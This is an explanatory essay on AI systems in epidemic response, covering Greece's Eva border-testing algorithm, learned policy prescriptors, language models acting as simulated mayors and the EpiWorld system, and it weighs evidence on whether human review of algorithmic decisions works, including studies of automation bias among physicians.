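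Bastani and colleagues then trained machine-learning models to identify countries whose travellers had a prevalence above 0.5%, using up to 14 days of published data. The models ranked a high-risk country above a low-risk one between 50% and 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Letting the model learn a separate adjustment for each country raised the figure to 62%. One likely reason for the weak results is that travellers differ from the people at home. Visitors from Germany, for example, were younger than German adults in general. But the designers treated Eva's estimates as the true prevalence, and those are noisy for small countries, so some of the models' apparent failures may have been errors in the estimates.

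All four alternatives in the table were also automatic rules, so the table does not compare Eva with an epidemiologist drawing up the list from the same forms and border results. The comparison is good evidence for using fresh results from the travellers themselves, but it does not measure the effect of removing human approval. Eva would have found the same infections if an official had signed its list unchanged each morning. The argument against requiring approval is that Eva had to produce its allocations within minutes of receiving the day's forms, and nobody could have checked thousands of passengers in that time.

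### Infections found and illness prevented

The figure of 1.85 is a counterfactual estimate of infections found at the border. In USC's *How Greece let in tourists and kept out COVID-19*, Kimon Drakopoulos, another of the designers, said "I believe we saved lives". He may be right, but the evaluation did not estimate illness or deaths prevented.

The designers published only ratios, for privacy reasons, but other figures allow a rough estimate of the numbers. According to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, between 2 and 5 in every 1,000 border tests were positive. At 5,400 tests a day, the system would have caught roughly 11 to 27 infected travellers daily, of whom random testing would have missed about 5 to 12. Many others entered untested. If testing a sixth of arrivals at random finds about a sixth of the infected ones, finding 1.85 times as many still leaves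 more than two-thirds undetected.

It is harder to establish whether those extra finds slowed the epidemic in Greece. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* (Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared 389 virus genomes from Greek patients with thousands from other countries to work out which infections had come from abroad. The imported share was 41% in March, 11.5% from April to June under strict travel restrictions, and 8.8% from July to September, after the borders reopened. The researchers conclude that screening and other public health measures prevented onward transmission from imported cases.

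The evidence from Kostaki and colleagues cannot isolate Eva's contribution. Greece was also using masks, social distancing and local lockdowns, and the full version of Eva started more than a month after the borders opened. The imported share can also fall simply because local infections rise. The summer sample covered 0.8% of diagnosed cases and included very few from the tourist islands, although Kostaki and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Eva, argue that they would have seen imported strains spreading among Athenians who had holidayed there.

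A survey of antibodies in leftover blood samples has similar limits. By December 2020, an estimated 2.58% of people in Crete had been infected, compared with 10.75% on the mainland, even though about two million travellers had visited the island that summer. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* suggests border measures as one explanation, but notes that many visitors came from countries with few cases and that tourists tend to keep to their own families and friends. The survey cannot show how many people in Crete would have been infected if the same tourists had come without Eva in place.

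### The decisions that officials kept

Nobody approved Eva's daily list, so the allocation was end-to-end. Officials were on the loop, since they could see the estimates and allocations on their dashboards and controlled Eva's operating limits. The General Secretariat of Public Health set each port's testing budget and changed it during the summer. The national committee of experts allowed laboratories to pool samples in groups of five, but rejected larger pools and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy.

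Rules for whole countries had a human in the loop. Greece could "grey-list" a country, requiring everyone travelling from it to have a negative laboratory test before arrival. Eva identified candidate countries, and an estimated prevalence of about 0.5% usually prompted a discussion. The COVID-19 taskforce then considered the case, and the Prime Minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. The government grey-listed ten countries that summer.

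Grey-listing a country had much wider effects than testing a traveller. Bastani and colleagues estimate that a week after a grey-listing took effect, arrivals from the country were 39% lower than they would otherwise have been, and prevalence among those who still came was 44% lower. The government had to decide a week ahead to give travellers notice, and a mistake could damage both diplomatic relations and hotel bookings. In theory the designers could have calculated the best threshold, but officials would have had to state how many tourists they would give up to prevent one infected arrival. Officials did not want to commit to a number and wanted room for other considerations.

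Eva's estimates still helped with grey-listing decisions. The designers compared the actual grey-listings with a scenario in which Greece grey-listed the same countries nine days later, the typical delay in published case counts. They estimate that acting earlier kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva found at the border. This benefit came from decision support, which Eva provided during the same summer as the automated testing.

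Officials were equally reluctant to put a price on an infection when the designers planned the transport of samples, so the designers built a tool that showed the trade-off between cost and infections found. Increasing the number of routes between ports and laboratories from 31 to 43 would have cost more but found only slightly more infections. Officials could weigh that against what they knew about local conditions.

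### Why the designers chose methods that officials could follow

Throughout the design and operation of Eva, its designers met twice a week with a government committee of scientists and policymakers. Some members at first thought the exploration tests were a waste. The designers showed them a chart of each group's estimated prevalence with a confidence interval. A group with a moderate estimate might have an interval that extended well into dangerous levels, and a few tests would settle whether its prevalence was really that high. The index's simplicity also helped, because it gave each group a single score that officials could compare with its estimated prevalence.

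The designers also had a statistical reason to avoid more complex models. Bastani and colleagues trained a gradient boosted machine, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, on 67,154 data points from the two weeks before 1 September. They then added one fictional infected passenger from a single country and trained it again. Changes in the estimates for other countries ranged from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules, even though the data on that country's own travellers had not changed.

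An official who saw such a jump on a dashboard would have good reason to distrust the system. The designers wanted a method in which one more positive test could never lower any group's estimate. They prove that their empirical Bayes method has this property as the number of groups approaches infinity, which is reassuring but does not guarantee it for 170 countries.

The project's developers draw two other lessons from it. They asked lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers what information the form could properly request, and left out details such as occupation that might have improved the predictions but were too intrusive. They also kept the grouping, estimation and allocation steps separate, so that they could change one without rebuilding the others. If vaccination had begun that summer, they could have added vaccinated travellers as a new group. Keeping the steps separate is a practical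 answer to the worry that knowledge of the disease will change, but people still have to notice the change and decide what to do about it.

### Criticism and later use

Officials received explanations that travellers did not. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reviewed the screening introduced in July and found that the official website did not make clear how a traveller's country of residence and recent journeys affected the assessment. The government could have published the general method without revealing each day's risk scores, since a full explanation might help some people avoid tests by giving false answers.

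In *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Kritikos (2020) warned that algorithms still under development could make errors and expose people to stigma. He also questioned how travellers could give informed consent when the form was compulsory, and called for algorithmic impact assessments, thorough validation and constant monitoring by health and data protection authorities. Eva's season had ended by then, and its designers published an evaluation the next year that partly answered his question about effectiveness. But they were evaluating their own system and measured infections found, so their study did not replace the independent scrutiny he wanted.

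Bastani made the code public so that other countries could adapt it, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in epidemic control, still uses Eva as its example of test allocation. INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, an award notice from a professional society for operations research, calls Eva a "blueprint" for high-stakes algorithmic decisions in public policy. The emphasis on transparency may well carry over to other decisions, but the learning method will be harder to apply to systems that choose whole policies, because a school closure does not produce a clear result within two days, as a laboratory test does.

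Even another border agency would need laboratories, staff and transport as well as the code. Greece had 32 laboratories, 400 health workers at the ports and couriers who moved samples twice a day. The designers planned to use no more than 80% of each laboratory's capacity, so that a breakdown or a busy weekend would not delay results.

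## The case for letting a learned system choose the measures

A system that chose school closures could not learn from real results as Eva did, because it would have to wait weeks for each result and would sometimes have to close schools just to see what happened. Researchers therefore train such systems on simulated epidemics. These systems are attractive because they can compare far more plans than a committee can and can revise their choice every week as new data arrive.

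### State, action and reward

Remy and Bent (2022), in *Learning to Act*, show how this works with software from IBM Research Africa. A learning algorithm controls the restrictions in a simulated epidemic, in steps of two weeks. At each step it receives the state, which is the fraction of the population in each group of the model, such as the susceptible and the infected. It then chooses an action, a number from 0 to 99 that sets how strict the restrictions are. The simulator returns the new state and a reward, which is higher when fewer people catch the disease. After many attempts, the algorithm arrives at a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward over the epidemic. For vaccines, the action could instead be the number of doses to send to each region.

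The reward determines what the algorithm learns. When it counts only infections, the algorithm learns a very strict policy. Remy and Bent also describe a version that includes the cost of the restrictions. The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = −(infections + w × days of closure),

where w is the number of extra infections worth accepting to avoid one day of closure. Suppose a simulator predicts the following results for three plans in one city. The last three columns give infections + w × days of closure, so the lowest total is best.

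| Plan | Infections | Days of closure | w = 50 | w = 100 | w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 60 | **5,000** | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 30 | 5,500 | **7,000** | 13,000 |
| Light | 8,000 | 10 | 8,500 | 9,000 | **11,000** |

The system would choose the strict plan if w is 50, the middle plan if it is 100 and the light plan if it is 300, although the virus and the forecasts are the same each time. It would not choose a plan with 9,000 infections and 40 days of closure at any value of w, because the middle plan is better on both counts. The plans that no other plan beats on both counts are called the Pareto front.

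### Prescriptors and the XPRIZE challenge

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, searched for such a front early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained one neural network, the predictor, on case and restriction data from many countries to forecast infections under a given set of restrictions. A second network, the prescriptor, chose the restrictions. Because nobody knew the right choices to train it on, they instead generated many prescriptors, scored them with the predictor, recombined the best ones and repeated the process.

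In these simulations, closing schools and workplaces had the largest and most reliable effect on cases. The prescriptors kept switching measures on and off, for example by opening schools in alternate weeks, which the researchers took as a hint that schools could open on fewer days a week. Miikkulainen and colleagues called the system a proof of concept and wrote that the data were still too limited to say that a particular country could safely lift a particular measure on a particular date.

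Cognizant, the technology company where most of these researchers worked, then held the Pandemic Response Challenge with XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, teams predicted cases from November 2020 to January 2021, and the best went on to prescribe measures in January and February.

Under XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020), a prescriptor took in a region's past cases and restrictions, along with weights for how costly each of 12 kinds of measure would be there. Closing public transport, for instance, might cost London much more than Los Angeles. The prescriptor then produced up to ten day-by-day plans with different trade-offs, each covering up to 90 days. Nobody could try the plans on real populations, so a standard predictor estimated the cases that would follow. A prescriptor's score in each region was the number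 of rivals it beat on both cases and weighted strictness. Judges also considered how usable, fair and well explained the models were.

The organisers gave all the measures equal weight in one test and drew the weights at random in another. The contest therefore tested how well a model could follow priorities set by others, and left open what those priorities should be. A team from Valencia won first place and $250,000, according to MIT Media Lab's *Alum Nuria Oliver co-leads XPRIZE-winning team*.

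*Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) later combined the entries by training neural networks to imitate all 169 prescriptors and evolving the imitations for 100 generations. The resulting models beat about three-quarters of the imitated entries' best trade-offs on both counts. This kind of search is attractive because a single region has about 10^620 possible schedules for 90 days. But the same predictor guided the search and scored the results, and all measures were weighted equally, so a level of school closure counted no more than a level of mask rules.

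Some of the teams were working with local governments, and *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) reports that the results informed decision makers in some cases. The prescriptors therefore served as decision support in those cases, but this does not show that their advice reduced infections.

### A language model as mayor

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) instructed GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, to act as the mayor of a simulated city of one million people. Each week for a year, the model received the latest case count and five past weeks from its memory, forecast the next week's cases and set business restrictions between 0% and 100%. The simulator applied those restrictions without human approval.

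At the start of the epidemic, each infected person infects two others on average. Restrictions at level G (from 0 to 1) reduce this to

R = 2 × (1 − 0.8 × G),

so a full shutdown brings R down to 0.4, and a shutdown of 62.5% is just enough to stop growth. In one version of the city, only the mayor's restrictions change people's behaviour. In the other, people also become more careful by themselves as cases rise, and less careful as cases fall. At 2,000 reported cases a day, this caution alone halves transmission.

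Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested four kinds of mayor in each city, with ten runs of each. The basic mayor was a single copy of the model. The second also received a paragraph explaining how infections, immunity, restrictions and behaviour affect one another. The third averaged the decisions of ten copies, and the fourth combined the averaging with the explanation. The table compares total cases over the year with those under the basic mayor.

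| Mayor | Only restrictions change behaviour | People also react to cases |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten copies, no explanation | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten copies with explanation | About half as many | About a third fewer |

Averaging made the uninformed mayor perform worse, partly because a single copy that lifted all restrictions could lower the average. If nine copies choose 65% and one chooses 0%, the average is 58.5%. R is then about 1.06 instead of 0.96, so the epidemic grows instead of shrinking.

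The model also tended to repeat its previous decision. Other things being equal, it chose weaker restrictions when its memory included more cases, a pattern resembling habituation. A human mayor might do the same, but the experiment didn't compare the model with a human mayor or with a simple rule such as "close when cases pass 1,000", so it can't show whether the model would do better than either.

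In the city where only restrictions change behaviour, the informed mayor restricted businesses more, and whether that was an improvement depends on w. The result from the other city is more persuasive, because the informed mayor acted earlier and so had fewer cases with a similar average reduction in transmission.

The test was also easier than a real emergency because the case counts were always accurate and on time, and the explanation described exactly how the simulated city worked. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested only one model in full, after finding GPT-4 inconsistent in preliminary trials. They conclude that a language model's unaided output may be insufficient for high-stakes policy.

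### Planning inside a learned simulator

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan wrote the equations of their city by hand. A world model is a simulator that learns from data how a situation changes in response to actions. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* describes an epidemic with two linked processes:

next state = P(current state, current action),

observation = Ω(current state, previous action),

with randomness in both. The state includes true infections, immunity and behaviour, none of which officials see directly. They see observations, such as reported cases. The action appears in both lines because a measure can change the data as well as the disease, for example by making tests scarcer.

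The same work includes a trial with data from all 50 American states. A language model proposed measures over six weeks from September 2022, and a second one, trained on COVID-19 data, predicted the trend in hospitalisations. Hospitalisations fell by an average of 46.5% with GPT-4o-mini choosing the measures and 39.1% with Qwen-7B, compared with 37.1% under the measures that states actually used, so most of the decline would have happened anyway. When the researchers used the simulated results to improve Qwen-7B's instructions, the fall reached 48.7%. They also trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that counted only hospitalisations at the end of the six weeks. This is equivalent to setting w at zero, so the reward did not penalise unnecessary restrictions.

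*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a fuller system. A language model reads the surveillance data and public health protocols, which limit the measures suitable at each stage of an epidemic. It proposes measures, and a world model projects their effects across regions. Another component draws short lessons from simulated epidemics, for example that a certain kind of state needs stronger measures than the usual estimate suggests. The language model uses these lessons in later decisions.

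The researchers trained the world model on American data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested it on the Omicron wave of early 2022. They also used simulated COVID-19 and influenza epidemics. EpiPolicy-RL and EpidRLearn, two of the systems they compared it with, use reinforcement learning, while ADIOS uses an evolutionary search. The table shows how much each method cut hospitalisations over eight weeks, compared with the historical or reference policy.

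| Method | Omicron wave | Simulated COVID-19 | Simulated influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL | 22.2% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| ADIOS | 33.4% | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| EpidRLearn | 37.5% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| EpiWorld without lessons | 48.0% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| EpiWorld with lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

Under the historical measures, there were 406 hospitalisations per 100,000 people over the eight weeks, so a cut of 59.3% would leave about 165. This is a counterfactual estimate from the world model that nobody can check against the real wave. For every method, the Omicron figure is about 2.7 times the simulated COVID-19 figure, and the influenza figure is about 1.5 times the simulated COVID-19 figure. Separate tests on three epidemics would rarely agree so closely, so I would be wary of counting them as three independent confirmations.

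A comparison with a fixed rule is better evidence for letting a language model choose. The rule used the same tools and set restrictions in proportion to the epidemic's severity. It cut hospitalisations by 21.4%, while the language model without lessons cut them by 36.5% with almost the same average strictness. The gain therefore came from choosing better when and where to act.

Memon and colleagues also tried six language models on simulated COVID-19: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Adding lessons reduced hospitalisations with all six, from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 29.8% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ended with the fewest hospitalisations and GPT-5 with the most, so a more capable model did not necessarily choose better measures.

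The lessons could also do harm. Those from the Omicron wave lowered the benefit that the system predicted from stricter measures. When the researchers applied them to a simulated first wave, in which nobody was immune yet, the system responded too weakly and hospitalisations rose by 12.1%. Distribution shift therefore affected the choice of measures as well as the forecast. The world model was also overconfident, since ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained about 68%.

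### From a simulator to a population

Hardly any of these researchers argue for using such a system without supervision. Memon and colleagues leave final decisions and accountability with people. Meyerson and colleagues want their models to work within democratic decision making, with outside oversight. Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, propose agents that would detect outbreaks, assess the risk, draft warnings and recommend measures. They treat human approval as a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation, but expect the agents to gain autonomy as confidence in them grows.

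One reason for this caution is that a simulated population reacts only in the ways its designers or its training data allow. Real people may tire of restrictions or misreport what they do. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* cites a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% did not. In the paper's own simulations, false reports led the authorities to overestimate compliance and act too weakly or too late.

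Searching through many plans makes the problem worse, because the search favours plans whose benefits the simulator overstates. Suppose 100 plans would each really cut infections by 20%, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors of about 5 percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to cut infections by about 33%. A search through millions of plans has many more chances to find such errors.

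Researchers can test whether a system is exploiting errors in its world model. Memon and colleagues reran their policies for simulated COVID-19 in a separate simulator, and the ranking of the methods did not change. EpiWorld's reduction grew from 22.0% to 25.5%. This is good evidence that the system was not merely exploiting such errors. But the second simulator had also generated the world model's training data, so both could share wrong assumptions about people.

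Past epidemics provide a more realistic test, but Yang and colleagues warn that a language model may have been trained on accounts of what happened next. All six models tested in EpiWorld came out after the Omicron wave. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend running agents on live data without acting on their output.

Another reply is that the system does not need a perfect simulator if it can correct itself every week, as the simple feedback rule described earlier did. Weekly correction works best for measures that officials can adjust in small steps, such as limits on the size of gatherings. It works less well for school closures, because a mistake may take several weeks to show up in the data and pupils cannot get those weeks back. Meyerson and colleagues add that a simulator's errors can compound over time, and recommend keeping a human in the loop to catch glaring ones.

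### Who sets the goals

Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would still have to choose w, which is a moral and political decision. The simple reward counts an infection in a child the same as one in a nursing home, and a day of closure the same for an office worker as for a waiter. A designer can add weights for these differences, but each one is another judgement about whose losses matter more. Using a language model does not remove the need for such judgements. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan instructed the mayor that "the default stance should be to keep the city open", which favours lighter restrictions without giving a number.

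Defenders of these systems can answer that officials already make such trade-offs, usually without stating them. A government might accept 50 extra infections to avoid a day of closure in March and 500 in October without anyone noticing the inconsistency. Writing down how much weight each outcome gets would let the public see the choice and argue about it.

Officials could then set the weights and let the system choose the measures. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) describes this division of labour, in which the decision maker selects a trade-off and the prescriptor recommends the best strategy for achieving it. If the system also carried out that strategy, it would be end-to-end for each measure, even though people had chosen its goal.

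Small disagreements about the weight can have large effects. In the example of the three plans, the system switches from the strict plan to the middle one when w passes about 67. An official who sets w at 65 instead of 70 therefore gets 60 days of closure instead of 30, though few people could defend one of those numbers over the other.

Minimising the total would also rule out some reasonable plans. Suppose a fourth plan leads to 6,500 infections and 25 days of closure. None of the other three beats it on both counts, but for every value of w at least one of them has a lower total. A government might still prefer the fourth plan, perhaps because the law would not allow a 30-day closure or the public would not accept one. The designers could add a 25-day limit, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan list other constraints missing from their simulation, including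 constitutional limits, public opposition and poor coordination between jurisdictions.

This helps to explain why Eva's government partners kept their discretion over travel rules instead of fixing a weight. A weight agreed in advance would have committed them before they knew which country it would affect or how much diplomatic harm it would do.

Officials can avoid naming a number if the system shows them several plans with the predicted infections and closures for each. Miikkulainen and colleagues designed their system for this use, and wrote that it was meant to empower human decision makers, not replace them. The choice still reveals something about the officials' priorities. If they pick the middle plan from the original three based only on its infections and closures, they are valuing a day without closure at between 67 and 200 infections, and voters can ask whether they intended that.

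## The objection that a person in the loop is not in itself a safeguard

Officials shape what a system does before it acts when they set its goals or choose between the plans it offers. Many laws and policies instead rely on a person to check each output as it appears. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this check often fails because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. If he is right, keeping models advisory during a new epidemic protects the public less than it seems to.

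### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 policy documents, including proposed and enacted laws, official guidance and papers on two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool. He defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which is close to having a human in the loop. Twenty documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

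An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk sign every output. Giving staff real discretion does not solve the problem, because they often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently rejected a tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

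Policies that require meaningful involvement usually expect the reviewer to understand the algorithm and not depend on it. Studies that Green cites found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. They also found that training and explicit instructions to check do not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A health officer with this bias might quarantine a family because of an obviously mistaken contact match, or overlook a cluster of pneumonia cases because the software raised no alert.

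Green sees a mismatch in the task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Suppose software drafts 1,000 quarantine orders and 5% of them are wrong. An officer catches 60% of the wrong orders, which removes 30 mistakes, but she also cancels 4% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 38. Her review has raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 58. If 30% of the drafts were wrong, the same officer would remove 180 mistakes and add 28, cutting the total from 300 to 148. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

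e × c > (1 − e) × h,

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and h is the share of right outputs she spoils. Review therefore has the most to offer when the model is poor. This gives some support to keeping a person in the loop while a model is unvalidated, provided that c is high enough, which an agency would have to measure.

Some of the guidance Green reviewed warns that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. But if a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not show that nobody is checking.

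Green also argues that an ineffective check can do harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. Similarly, in an epidemic, an officer who signs 400 quarantine orders in an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds for each, but could still be blamed for the wrong ones.

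Courts have relied on human discretion in the same way. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that the score is useful only if it can change a sentence, in which case the court's worries about errors return.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm, with evidence that any human check works, and could not begin using it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. In an epidemic that doubles every five days, infections would grow 64-fold during a month of review, so agencies would have to do most of this work before an outbreak.

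Green's evidence is mixed and comes mainly from courts, police forces and welfare agencies. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how far training and better design could improve oversight. The strongest form of his argument is that an agency that relies on a human check should be able to show evidence that its staff can carry it out.

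### People and AI together, compared with either alone

If people were good at deciding when to trust an algorithm, a person and an algorithm together should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is largely a test of having a human in the loop.

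The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower. Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, as the table shows.

| Results included | g, compared with the better of person or AI alone |
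|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on content-creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Most emergency decisions, such as whether to isolate someone or which ward to open, are choices between fixed options.

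How good people were at the task relative to the AI had the largest effect on how well the two did together. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

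This comparison puts the combinations at a disadvantage because it selects the better party after the results are in. Officials facing a new disease do not know whether they or the model will perform better. Using one arrangement for both the hotel reviews and the birds would give an average accuracy of 68% with people alone, 73% with AI alone and 79.5% with the combination. Two tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show how a combination can be the best choice under uncertainty even when it is not the best at every task. That is a better argument for involving people early in an epidemic than the assumption that officials know more than the model.

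The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. None of the figures shows how well epidemiologists review epidemic forecasts.

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, then pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and called for larger independent audits.

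Newer AI has therefore not removed the gap. People and AI together did better in experiments that gave them different parts of the task, but that finding is exploratory, and other features of those experiments could explain it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

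The physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

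The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but no group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of help from correct advice. A physician who ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help that the other group received on those cases.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

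*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's advice. In this non-randomised study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 736 questions in total with help from a system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

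Citations made the physicians more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. When a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, she gave up her answer in 15 of 23 cases if she thought a cited source supported the AI, and in two of 25 if she didn't. The wrong answers with convincing citations may also have concerned harder questions, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. A wrong forecast that comes with a plausible reference to an earlier epidemic could mislead an official in the same way.

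Harm from wrong AI advice can be uncommon. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations. Much of this low figure is due to the model's own accuracy, since it was wrong in 120 observations, but the pathologists were misled in only about a tenth of those.

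*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments, including a check for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

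### Good advice that people reject

A reviewer can also make decisions worse by rejecting a model's correct answer. Chanda and colleagues found 171 cases in which the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The physicians did not adopt the right answer in 61 of these cases (36%).

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

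Later results were more favourable to physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Physicians with AI still did not outperform the AI alone. These trials used written cases that contained all the relevant information, which favours the AI. At a bedside, or in a health department during an outbreak, a person may know something that is not in the file.

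Rejecting a correct warning can do harm in an epidemic. If officials dismiss an accurate forecast of a surge and wait a week for confirmation, infections that double every five days will have grown 2.6-fold. Officials need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and telling them to be more sceptical would not provide it. If they distrust the model in general, they may correct a larger share of its wrong outputs but also spoil a larger share of its right ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians both accepted wrong AI outputs and rejected right ones, but made fewer of these errors when the AI showed reasoning based on tools whose use they could verify.

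### Workload and time pressure

The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At that pace, one official would need 177 hours to review one day's 850 border tests at the airport described earlier.

Direct evidence on time pressure is limited. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. Having less time would make any output harder to verify. The registration of the Pakistani trial, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts and pressure to be efficient among the expected causes of automation bias. But the trial varied the quality of the advice, not the workload, so it tested neither cause.

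A heavy workload can also make people ignore advice. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe this with a simple model. When a person and an algorithm disagree, the probability that the person follows the algorithm is

J = b − f(share of earlier cases in which the person saw a high-risk flag),

where b is the person's usual willingness to follow the advice and f grows with the share. An officer who can visit 20 households a day may act on nearly every alert if the software flags 15, but begin to dismiss them if it flags 200. In a growing epidemic the number of alerts rises with infections, so officials could become less responsive just as the danger increases.

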